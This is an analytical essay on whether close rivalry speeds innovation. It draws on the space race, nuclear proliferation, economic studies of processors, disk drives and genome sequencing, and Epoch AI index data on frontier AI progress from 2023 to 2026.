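When the Soviet Union did commit to the Moon, it ran two programmes at once, one to fly cosmonauts around it and one to land them, with different rockets and competing design bureaus. Sergei Korolev, who led the landing programme until his death in 1966, had also fallen out with the country's leading engine designer over which fuel to use. The Soviet Union had more internal competition than the United States but moved more slowly, partly because it divided a smaller budget. The N1 rocket, built for the landing, failed in all four test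 flights between 1969 and 1972. The second failure wrecked its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.

More than half of the fall in NASA's share of federal spending between 1966 and 1975 came before the Moon landing, so the table doesn't prove that American effort collapsed once the race was won. By 1966 NASA had paid for most of its factories, launch pads and test stands, and the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money. Total federal spending was also growing, so NASA's budget fell less in dollars than as a share, from about $5.9 billion in 1966 to $4.3 billion in 1969. In August 1968 NASA decided to build no more Saturn V Moon rockets beyond the 15 already ordered.

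Victory removed any pressure to reverse those cuts. In 1970 NASA cancelled three of the planned landings, although it had already built or ordered most of the hardware. It wanted one of the rockets for a space station, its budget was shrinking, and the near-disaster of Apollo 13 that April had renewed concern about the danger. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has walked there since. The Soviet Union gave up its own landing programme in 1974.

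Capability kept improving for a while after spending began to fall, because engineers were finishing work funded during the race. The Apollo 11 astronauts spent less than 22 hours on the Moon, while the crew of Apollo 17 stayed for about 75 hours and drove a vehicle. Someone measuring only what each flight achieved would have missed the slowdown until the flights stopped.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

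Crew members died in new American and Soviet spacecraft within three months of each other. On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo cabin killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. On 24 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed.

NASA's review board did not find the exact source of the fire, but it thought faulty wiring was the most likely cause. The cabin held pure oxygen at above normal air pressure and a great deal of flammable material, and the hatch opened inward, so the crew could not get out in time. The planners had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket was unfueled. The board also found poor design, workmanship and quality control. It described a team so absorbed in the difficult problems of spaceflight that it neglected ordinary questions of crew safety.

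The board did not name schedule pressure as the cause, but Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director, recalled in his memoir telling his staff that they had all been too eager about the schedule and had shut out the problems they saw every day. The two accounts are fairly consistent, because a deadline can make people less willing to stop a test and ask about a dangerous wire, even if it rarely makes anyone choose one.

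Schedule pressure is easier to see in the Soviet case. The three previous Soyuz craft had flown or tried to fly without a crew, and Komarov flew even though all three had serious failures. No Soviet crew had been in space for two years, during which American astronauts had flown ten Gemini missions, and political leaders wanted a success in the Russian Revolution's fiftieth anniversary year. The Soviet inquiry found that the main parachute had jammed in its container. The record of failed tests is reliable, but most of the evidence about political pressure comes from diaries and memoirs that appeared much later, and some of the more dramatic stories are doubtful.

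Each side then stopped flying crews, the United States for about 20 months and the Soviet Union for 18. NASA replaced the hatch, removed flammable materials and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad, while uncrewed flights continued. The pauses happened to overlap, so neither country pulled far ahead while the other made repairs. Apollo still reached the Moon before Kennedy's deadline, which suggests that a leader with some time to spare can take a long safety pause without losing the race.

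The race still affected what NASA was willing to risk. In August 1968 managers began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon, on only the third flight of the Saturn V and the first with people aboard. Engines had failed on the previous flight. The lander was late, and a flight without it would keep the programme moving. Reports that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon made the plan more attractive. But without a lander, the crew would have no spare engine if the main one failed. Apollo 8 succeeded, though it would probably be remembered very differently if that engine had not worked.

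### When more countries got the bomb

The races to build hydrogen bombs, missiles and Moon rockets were publicly funded and had two leading powers, so they can show the effect of gaining or losing one rival but not of having many. The spread of nuclear weapons is a better test of adding rivals, though the newcomers were much weaker. In 1964, according to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, the United States had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 5,200, while Britain had 310, France 4 and China 1. The nuclear contest was still between two main powers, and the system concentration index was also high.

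The emergence of France and China as nuclear powers did not speed up American warhead production. Production peaked in 1960, the year of the first French test, and the stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, three years after the first Chinese test, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). By 1980 the stockpile had fallen to about 24,100. China did help to start one new programme. In 1967 McNamara announced a missile defence system aimed at China, although he had held back from a full system against the Soviet Union for fear that it would respond with more missiles. The Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) notes that he insisted an agreement with the Soviet Union remained just as urgent.

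Agreements became more common as the number of nuclear states grew, but the two largest powers made most of the important ones. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, while France and China refused to sign. The non-proliferation treaty followed in 1968. That year the Soviet Union also agreed to discuss limits on its own weapons, and the American broadcast in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016) credits McNamara with this. The talks led to agreements in 1972 that limited missiles and missile defences for the United States and the Soviet Union only. The prospect of more nuclear states gave both governments a reason to cooperate, and the newer nuclear states' arsenals were small enough for the 1972 agreements to leave out.

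A third large arsenal makes that harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, required the two countries to exchange warhead totals, according to the Department of Energy's *Stockpile Numbers in Support of New START* (2011). In 2020 the American government wanted China to join talks on what should replace the treaty. China refused because its arsenal was far smaller. New START expired in February 2026.

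The size of the American arsenal changed more quickly when the country lost a rival than when it gained small ones. The stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed, to 13,708 a year later. But production of new weapons had already stopped in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), partly because safety and environmental violations had led the government to halt work at the plant that made plutonium cores. The stockpile then stayed between about 10,000 and 11,000 warheads until 2003, more than a decade after the Soviet collapse.

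## Genome sequencing, processors and disk drives

Economists have tried for decades to estimate how competition affects innovation, and unlike historians of arms races, they can compare hundreds of firms at once. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces their conflicting theories to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter argued that competition destroys the profits that reward an innovator. Arrow argued that a monopolist has little reason to innovate, because a new product mostly replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

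Suppose a monopolist earns 60 and a new method would raise that to 100. The monopolist would gain 40 by innovating, while an outsider who used the method to take over the whole market would gain 100. But if the outsider would only get a share of the market, leaving both firms earning 35, it would gain 35 by innovating first. The monopolist would earn 100 if it innovated first and 35 if it didn't, a difference of 65, so it should try harder than the outsider. A monopolist may therefore be slow to innovate until a rival threatens its market.

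### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, offered a way to reconcile the two views. In their model, every industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing. If level firms collude completely, they earn 50 each, so pulling ahead gains a firm 50. If they compete until neither makes a profit, pulling ahead gains it 100. More competition therefore makes level firms do more research to escape it. It makes a laggard do less, because catching up earns the laggard 50 if the firms will then collude but nothing, at least at first, if they will compete.

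Let π be the leader's profit and h the rate at which a laggard catches up by free copying. Let Δ measure competition, from 0.5 (complete collusion between level firms) to 1 (no profit for either). The rates at which firms innovate through their own research are then

level firm: e = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

laggard: √(h² + e² + 2π) − h − e

If π is 0.5 and h is 0.2, going from complete collusion to none raises the level firm's rate from 0.53 to 0.82 and lowers the laggard's from 0.42 to 0.29. Firms also spend less time level, because they pull ahead faster and catch up more slowly. With these numbers, total innovation in the industry follows a very shallow inverted U, rising from 0.782 to a peak of 0.785 and then falling to 0.753.

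Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 firms in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting was highest at margins of about 5 percent, close to the typical margin. Their coefficients imply that an industry with a 10 percent margin produced about a third fewer patents than one at the peak, and that an industry with a zero margin produced more than 40 percent fewer.

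Successful innovation can reduce competition, so the study also used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatizations and the European single market, and the curve hardly changed. Industries whose firms were close in productivity patented more at every level of competition, and their curve was steeper, as the model predicts.

This is good evidence that close rivals behave differently from distant ones, but it gives little indication of how many rivals are best. The model has at most two firms per industry, and profit margins do not measure the number of firms, since two firms in a price war can have thinner margins than ten that avoid undercutting each other.

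Later work also suggests that the curve is less general. Juan Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, reanalysed the same British data and found a break in the early 1980s, when American courts became friendlier to patent holders. Innovation rose with competition before the break and had no clear relation to it afterwards. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relation in American industries, and suggested this was because American firms were further apart technologically than British ones. This fits the model, but it also shows how easily the model can accommodate a different result. Griffith and Van Reenen describe earlier work which found that British industries became more innovative after they became less concentrated or more open to imports, although the firms with the largest market shares innovated most within each industry.

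The mechanism itself has held up better. In a laboratory experiment, *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz had participants play firms that paid for a chance to move one step up. When the experimenters cut the profits of tied firms, tied players invested more and players who were behind invested less, especially when the game was short. The experiment rules out most of the other explanations that industry data leave open, but it cannot show how large the effect would be for a company spending billions.

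### Celera and the public genome project

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990 and aimed to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a leading maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to do it in three years. The public project had finished only about 6 percent of the sequence by that autumn. It then changed its plans twice within a year.

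| | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1990 | none planned | 2005 |
| Plan of autumn 1998 | 2001 | 2003 |
| Plan of March 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Result | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Celera's arrival almost certainly explains why the public project decided to produce a draft so early. In early 1995, two of the project's leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed a faster, less exact approach that they thought could finish about five years ahead of schedule. The project chose to run pilot studies first and had little reason to hurry until Celera appeared, much as the Admiralty had the idea of armoured ships years before it had a reason to build them quickly.

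The race's contribution to the speed is harder to determine. Celera's sister company had developed a new machine that needed much less human labour, and sold it to both sides. That machine made Celera's challenge possible, but it also sped up the public project, which would have used better machines even without a rival. However, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement, partly in response to Celera.

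Both teams gave up some quality to be early. The public draft left out about a tenth of the part of the genome that holds nearly all the genes. It had about 150,000 gaps, compared with 341 in the finished version, and the team often did not know the order of neighbouring pieces. The loss was temporary only because the public project kept working for three years after celebrating the draft, while Celera turned to developing drugs. Two companies racing each other might have stopped at the draft.

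Celera also gained from copying the public project's data, which was put online every day. It combined this data with its own, so it needed to do only about half the sequencing it had first planned. The public scientists could not use Celera's data in the same way, because the company restricted its use.

Those restrictions slowed later research. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that were free from the start with 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first and controlled until the public project sequenced them too. Celera's control lasted two years at most, but it reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30 percent. One way Williams checked whether Celera's genes were simply less interesting was to follow them over time, and she found that research on them increased once they became free. Celera's genes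 were about 6 percent of all genes, so earlier access to the rest could easily have outweighed the loss. Still, the loss would not show up if progress were measured only up to the date of the draft genome.

### Would Intel have been faster alone?

The best-known evidence against the claim comes from the market for personal computer processors, where Intel and AMD sold about 95 percent of the chips. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimate that quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster if AMD had never existed.

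The estimate comes from a simulation, because AMD was present throughout Goettler and Gordon's data, which cover 1993 to 2004. In the model, each firm sets a price and a research budget every quarter. Success makes its chip 20 percent better, and a larger budget makes success more likely. A firm that is behind gets more progress for the same money because it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide each quarter whether to upgrade or wait for a better or cheaper chip. Goettler and Gordon chose values for seven unknowns, such as how much buyers would pay for speed, so that the model's prices, market shares, research spending and rates of improvement came close to the real ones. They then ran the model without AMD, and again with a second Intel in AMD's place.

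| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two equal Intels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best chip improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $652 million |
| Total benefit to consumers over time | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion | $3,012 billion |

Without competitors, Intel would have spent twice as much on research and made one additional 20 percent improvement about every ten years. Consumers would have paid about 50 percent more per chip and been about $12 billion a year worse off.

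Without AMD, Intel would have worked harder to improve its chips. Chips last, so Intel has to make a better one to sell to someone who already owns one. By 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements. Intel would have faced this pressure even without AMD, and it could have charged more for each upgrade, which would have made research more profitable.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim than the well-known 4.2 percent. The two equal Intels are the closest rivals in the simulation, yet they improve their chips the most slowly, because they cut prices so far that a better chip earns them little. This is Schumpeter's argument, and it applies here even though neither firm is hopelessly behind.

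The result depends heavily on features of this market, as Goettler and Gordon show by changing them in their model. Two firms innovate faster than one when buyers care enough about quality and little enough about price. They also do so when first-time buyers arrive quickly enough, because a monopolist then no longer has to persuade its existing customers to upgrade.

Copying has a more complicated effect. At the level estimated for chips, a firm soon loses its lead, so leading is worth less. When the copying advantage is cut to about 40 percent of that level in a simulation, two equal firms innovate 11 percent faster than a monopolist. With no copying, the firms compete hard at first, then the laggard gives up and the leader reduces its effort.

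The 4.2 percent difference is also small enough that changing fairly technical assumptions can reverse it. If firms in the model ignore how current sales reduce future sales, the duopoly innovates slightly faster than the monopoly.

Events after 2004 suggest that the simulation may understate AMD's effect. From 2007 to 2017 Intel's mainstream desktop chips had at most four cores, and for much of that time AMD's designs were weak. AMD released Ryzen, with up to eight cores, in March 2017. Intel offered six cores that October and eight a year later. Most computer buyers were replacing an old machine by then, so under the model Intel should have kept improving its chips even without a rival. But Intel was struggling with its next manufacturing process, most programs could not use many cores, and Intel had probably begun work on the six-core chip before it saw Ryzen.

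Close rivalry affected reliability at least once. AMD and Intel announced their first one-gigahertz chips two days apart in March 2000, as AMD was reaching parity with Intel in quality. That summer Intel released a 1.13-gigahertz chip and recalled it within a month, after reviewers found that it crashed. Buyers could see the fault quickly, so the mistake did less harm than an open magazine door at Jutland.

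### Disk drives: from a dozen firms to three

The number of firms never changes in the processor data, but it changed several times among hard disk drive makers. About a dozen companies made drives in 1996, and only three were left after two decades of mergers and exits. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) uses this history to estimate how innovation varies with the number of competitors.

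In Igami and Uetake's model, one firm at a time can act. It can invest to lower its costs, offer to buy a rival, leave the industry or do nothing. They work out each firm's costs from its market share, assuming that a firm with lower costs sells more. They then estimate the costs of investing and merging that best explain what the firms did.

The incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three and then levels off, a pattern Igami and Uetake call a plateau. A monopolist's innovations would mostly replace its own products, while two or three firms have to get ahead of each other. In the 2016 draft of their paper, adding rivals beyond three or four firms still raises innovation slowly in the early years and at the most productive firms. It often lowers innovation at weak firms and late in the industry's life, because those firms may soon have to leave anyway.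 These firms resemble the laggards of the inverted U, but they are not numerous or important enough to pull the whole curve down.

Extra firms may increase the number of innovations more than they advance the best technology. In slides from 2019, Igami and Uetake simulate the disk drive industry under different merger rules. The industry produces about 45 innovations if regulators allow mergers all the way to monopoly, about 49 if they block mergers once three firms are left, and 50 if they block them once six are left. But the average level of the best technology barely changes, rising from 13.62 under the loosest rule to 13.75 under the strictest on the model's own scale. Part of the reason is that the rules have little effect until the industry is already concentrated, so the average number of firms rises only from 5.8 to 6.5.

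"Innovation" here means making drives more cheaply. Igami and Uetake assume that storage density, which doubled about every year and was the main source of improvement in drives, grows at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. That assumption was a reasonable way to keep the model manageable, but it means the plateau is evidence about production costs and can't show whether rivals sped up the main technical advance.

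In *Mergers and innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021) studied the mergers that cut the number of disk-drive makers from five to three in 2011 and 2012, comparing what followed with an estimate of what would have happened without the mergers. Research spending rose and patenting fell, which they attribute mostly to less duplication and fewer patents taken out to block competitors. Seagate and Toshiba then released more new models, while Western Digital released fewer. Regulators had made Western Digital keep the business it bought separate for years, so it had less chance to combine research teams.

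This suggests that going from five rivals to three did no general harm to innovation, which fits the plateau. But the estimate of what would have happened without the mergers is uncertain. The market is worldwide, so there is no unaffected region to compare with, and floods in Thailand disrupted production at about the same time.

Igami's study of disk drives from 1981 to 1998 seems to contradict the story about Intel. Established drive makers were slower than new entrants to adopt new kinds of drive, although they could do it more cheaply and had good reason to adopt them first. At least 51 percent of the delay came from reluctance to compete with their own existing products. Intel had to innovate to compete with chips its customers had already bought, whereas a better drive would have taken revenue from the old drives these firms were still selling.

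### What carries over to AI

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and the disk-drive estimates change most when there are so few firms. If those estimates applied to AI, a merger that left one or two companies would slow innovation considerably, while a sixth or seventh company would add little. AI also resembles these industries in the very high fixed cost of training, which limits how many firms can survive and makes duplicated research expensive. That expense is one reason a merger that reduced five companies to three might do little damage.

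Copying is at least as fast in AI as in processors, where it reduced the value of a lead. In Goettler and Gordon's model, moderately better protection against copying makes two close rivals innovate faster, while complete protection eventually makes the laggard give up. The new safeguards ChinaTalk describes could therefore speed up competition or end it, depending on how well they work and how much followers can learn in other ways.

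The argument about durable goods applies much less well to AI. Most customers rent AI by the month or pay for what they use, so a company with no rivals would keep earning from a model it had stopped improving. It would be closer to the disk-drive maker with an old product still on sale. Many customers are also new, and in the processor model a growing market favours two firms over one. Both differences suggest that a monopoly in AI would improve its products more slowly than the Intel monopoly in the simulation.

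Goettler and Gordon's own test of durability makes this less certain. When they let chips lose up to 20 percent of their quality each quarter, innovation fell, and it fell faster with two firms than with one. People who expect to use a product only briefly will pay less for a better one. But a rented service is a more extreme case, because the customer owns nothing afterwards, and their model doesn't handle it well.

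The other large difference is that AI companies have paid for much of their research with investors' money. In the processor model, price competition discourages research because it reduces the profit from a better chip. AI companies can keep spending on research even while a price war wipes out their margins. In the working-paper version of their study, Aghion and colleagues predicted that firms under more pressure from debt may innovate more, particularly when competition is weak, and British patent data supported this. Patient investors relieve a company of that pressure, so a lone AI leader with plenty of money might become complacent sooner than one with loans to repay. When several companies compete, investors may be covering their losses because they expect one company to win most of the market. If so, they could stop funding all of them once that seems unlikely.

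## The pace of frontier AI since 2023

OpenAI, which was well funded, led AI development alone for about a year. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other public model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Since then, no model has held the top score for as long as four months. If close rivals speed up development, progress should have been slower during OpenAI's year in the lead than afterwards, and OpenAI should have sped up once it lost that lead.

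### GPT-4's year at the top

Epoch AI calculates the index much like an IQ score, estimating one underlying ability from results on many benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch recalculates every score as it adds models and tests, so scores change slightly between editions. Except where noted, the scores below are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

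GPT-4 scored 126.2. Its closest competitor in 2023 was Anthropic's Claude Instant, about 5 points behind, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was 9 points behind that December. OpenAI's own GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November, was cheaper and could handle longer documents, but it scored slightly lower than the original. The record did not move during GPT-4's year in the lead, which ended when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. Over the next ten months, the record rose by 16 points, reaching 142.7 by the end of 2024.

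The flat year is weaker support for the claim than it looks, because it came straight after a big jump. In an earlier edition that goes back further, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 at 125.8 a year later. OpenAI gained about 7 points in a year when no other company had a public model close to its own. Over the jump and the flat year together, the pace averaged about 4 points a year. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but a company that trains one huge model at a time will alternate between jumps and flat periods whether or not it has rivals.

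Two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, also accounted for 12.7 points of the 16-point gain, in September and December 2024. They were the first reasoning models to set records. After GPT-4's lead ended and before o1-mini's release, the record rose only 3.5 points, or about 6.5 a year. Competition may well have raised the pace from 4 points a year to 6.5, but the difference is small enough that one or two release dates could account for it.

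The pace doesn't track the number of close rivals very well either. In July 2024 Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google all had models within 3 points of each other, and nobody set a new record for the next seven weeks. OpenAI then made the largest advance of the period, and by December its lead over the nearest competitor was 7.5 points, larger than GPT-4's had been. The advance came just after the field was at its most crowded, which fits the idea that OpenAI wanted to escape its rivals, but OpenAI had started the work much earlier. Reuters reported on a forerunner of the project, called Q*, in November 2023, when no other model matched GPT-4.

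### Who has held the lead

In July 2026 Epoch AI counted 17 leading models since GPT-4, with a median of about seven weeks in the top position. OpenAI often replaced its own model, so a new leading model did not always mean a new leading company. The September data also contain 17 record-setting models after GPT-4, but the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* incorrectly reported the July count as the lead changing hands 17 times.

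| Company in the lead | From | Days | Best score by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | 126.2 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 126.5 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 128.8 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 130.0 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | 142.7 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | 144.6 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 150.3 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 153.1 |
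| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 (to 1 September) | 162.5 |

Between early 2024, when GPT-4's year in the lead ended, and September 2026, OpenAI led for 73 percent of the time, Anthropic for 23 percent and Google for 4 percent. OpenAI also made 12 of the 17 record-setting models, and it always overtook Anthropic and Google before either could beat its own record. The period is therefore better described as having one frequent leader, repeatedly challenged, than as having no leader.

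Some of these changes are doubtful. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score alone is about 121 to 130. Epoch's July edition put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly above Claude Fable 5, so the last change in the table does not appear in that edition. Epoch treats any increase as a new record and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

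The index also leaves out unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), some partners were using it before the public could. OpenAI led among released models at the time, but Anthropic may have had a better unreleased one.

Leading AI models are now overtaken sooner, even when they start with a similar advantage. GPT-4 was about 5 points ahead of its nearest competitor in 2023 and kept the lead for 352 days. GPT-5.5 Pro was nearly 6 points ahead when OpenAI released it in April 2026, but Anthropic passed it 47 days later.

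In September 2026 OpenAI retook the lead on Epoch's index when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. In November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on the index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2. Anthropic's model was therefore only 0.3 points behind OpenAI's previous one on that test. Because OpenAI chose which tests to publish, the comparison is better evidence of how closely it watches Anthropic than of which model is better.

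OpenAI and Anthropic led the index in the summer of 2026, within a point of each other. The best models from Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies were 5 to 7 points behind. Google may since have caught up. In November, Mowshowitz collected very favourable user reactions to its Gemini Neon, though user reactions are weaker evidence than index scores.

### When progress sped up

The explanations for faster progress imply different timing. If rivalry was the cause, the pace should have picked up from about March 2024. Reasoning models should have caused a jump in September 2024, mostly in mathematics and programming. More computing power should have raised the pace gradually, and AI's help with AI research should have mattered mainly in the past year or so.

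Epoch AI finds that the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a speed-up of roughly 90 percent. The change came only weeks after GPT-4 lost its lead and five months before the first reasoning models, so the timing seems to favour rivalry over reasoning models as the explanation.

The estimated speed-up in spring 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sudden jump that September, when reasoning models appeared, could have produced it even if nothing had changed by spring. Epoch AI has also fitted separate trend lines to the record-setting models that don't reason and to those that do. The first rises about 6 points a year and the second about 14, and the second was already 4.7 points higher than the first in September. If the same history is described with two lines that have to meet, the steeper line must start well before September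 to climb those 4.7 points. Extended backwards, Epoch AI's two lines cross in early February 2024. METR's time horizons sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024, which fits reasoning models better than the loss of GPT-4's lead.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results that had not been used in the fitting. On three of the measures, two separate lines described progress best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no speed-up. It comes from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

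The difference between the measures weakens the case for rivalry as the main explanation. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Those fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Fear of a rival should improve models more broadly, unless companies compete hardest in the fields where improvement is easiest. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

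The best evidence for a cause other than reasoning comes from the models that don't reason. The top score among them rose 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus and 11 points in the year after it, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch's figure of 6 points a year averages over this change. But more than two-thirds of the 11 points came after OpenAI had shown that reasoning worked, and Epoch notes that companies began to use more reinforcement learning generally over the same months. Some of the new methods probably improved ordinary models too. Rivalry therefore plausibly contributed to the speed-up of 2024, but there is no period in which it acted alone.

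More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a laboratory improves by 12 points a year and releases a model once a year. On an average day, its public model is six months old and 6 points behind its private one. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to half a point. The switch gives the public record a one-time gain of 5.5 points, although the research has not sped up. Epoch's researchers repeated their analysis with a method meant to remove this effect and still found faster progress.

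A more basic objection is that the index has no natural unit. *General capability* notes that its intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as IQ's do, and that people design benchmarks with existing models in mind. If test makers and AI companies both began to focus on mathematics and programming at the same time, the index would rise quickly for models that had improved mainly in those areas. This makes the 90 percent figure doubtful, but it does not explain the speed-up in METR's horizons, which use a different scale.

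### Computing power, money and help from AI

Companies have used more computing power every year, both to train models and to let them reason for longer. This must have helped, but differences in training compute explain little about which company was ahead. By Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later, yet Grok 4 scored 3 points lower. In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly equalled GPT-5 with about a seventh of its training compute. However, these figures exclude the computing power that companies use for experiments.

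The effects of money and rivalry are even harder to separate. Investors may fund several companies because each could win, in which case competition caused some of the growth in computing power. But competition also divides the total computing power among more companies, and the index cannot show how much that slows each one down.

AI's help with research came too late to explain the pace of progress in 2024, but it could explain much of the pace in 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group, METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. The evidence included Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and unreleased Anthropic models. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

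OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also suggests this. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the company's first public model to reach OpenAI's "high" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The level is a judgement about what the model can do, and a model could reach it without OpenAI's research having doubled in speed.

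A recent doubling in the pace of improvement would barely be visible in public scores yet. Epoch's trend line predicted a score of about 165 for early September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, well inside the expected range. If public models began to improve at 28 points a year instead of 14, the record score would take about five months to rise above that range. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work in 2026, which makes the most recent scores harder to interpret.

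If the doubling is real, a company gains more from being ahead, because its best model speeds up its own research. Its rivals then have a stronger reason to catch up but find it harder to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed close so far, which suggests that neither has gained much more from this speedup than the other.

OpenAI has also published figures showing how its models' perplexity (how badly they predict text) after initial training has fallen over time. These figures could help separate the explanations because they describe models before reasoning training. If perplexity fell steadily through 2024, the speed-up came mainly from later stages of training. A faster fall soon after February 2024 would be harder to attribute to reasoning and would fit either rivalry or more computing power. However, the figures cover only one company, and they are comparable only if OpenAI used the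 same text throughout and divided it into pieces the same way.

### How companies reacted to rivals

Direct reactions are better evidence about rivalry than trends are, because the cause is easier to identify. The clearest ones affected releases.

Google had the technology for a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. It had announced a conversational system, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not put it on general release. According to the New York Times, Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023 and merged its two main AI research groups in April.

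Google's scores did not improve nearly as quickly. Epoch puts PaLM, which Google described in April 2022 but didn't release at the time, at 114.6, and PaLM 2, released in May 2023, at 114.7. Both estimates are rough, but they show no leap between the two models. Gemini 1.0 Pro reached 116.9 that December. (Google's larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which might have scored much higher, is not in Epoch's data.) Google first took the lead in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT brought Google's releases forward immediately, but any effect on its research took much longer to appear.

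DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, is weaker evidence that competition speeds up AI development than people often suppose. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days later, but it had announced both o3-mini and the larger o3 in December, saying that o3-mini would come around the end of January. However, after R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI also let people use o3-mini without paying, as they could with R1 but not with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

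R1 scored 139.7, 3 points below o1, so OpenAI still had the best public model. The record stood until the end of March, when Google raised it. R1 may have influenced when OpenAI released its models and who could use them, but it had no visible effect on the best score.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025. OpenAI declared its own "code red" in early December and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that Altman paused projects outside the core business and moved teams to improving the company's models. He also said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's performance figures less than feared.

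No company can train a leading model from scratch in 23 days, so most of the work on GPT-5.2 must have been done before Gemini 3 came out. The alarm could have sped up the last stages of training and the launch, perhaps with less testing. Moving staff from other projects to model development could also speed up later models.

OpenAI began improving faster soon after a rival overtook it, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim. Its best score rose by 3.2 points between April and October 2025, or about 7 a year, and by 6.6 points between December 2025 and April 2026, or about 18 a year. The average gap between its record-setting models also shrank, from 58 days to 44.

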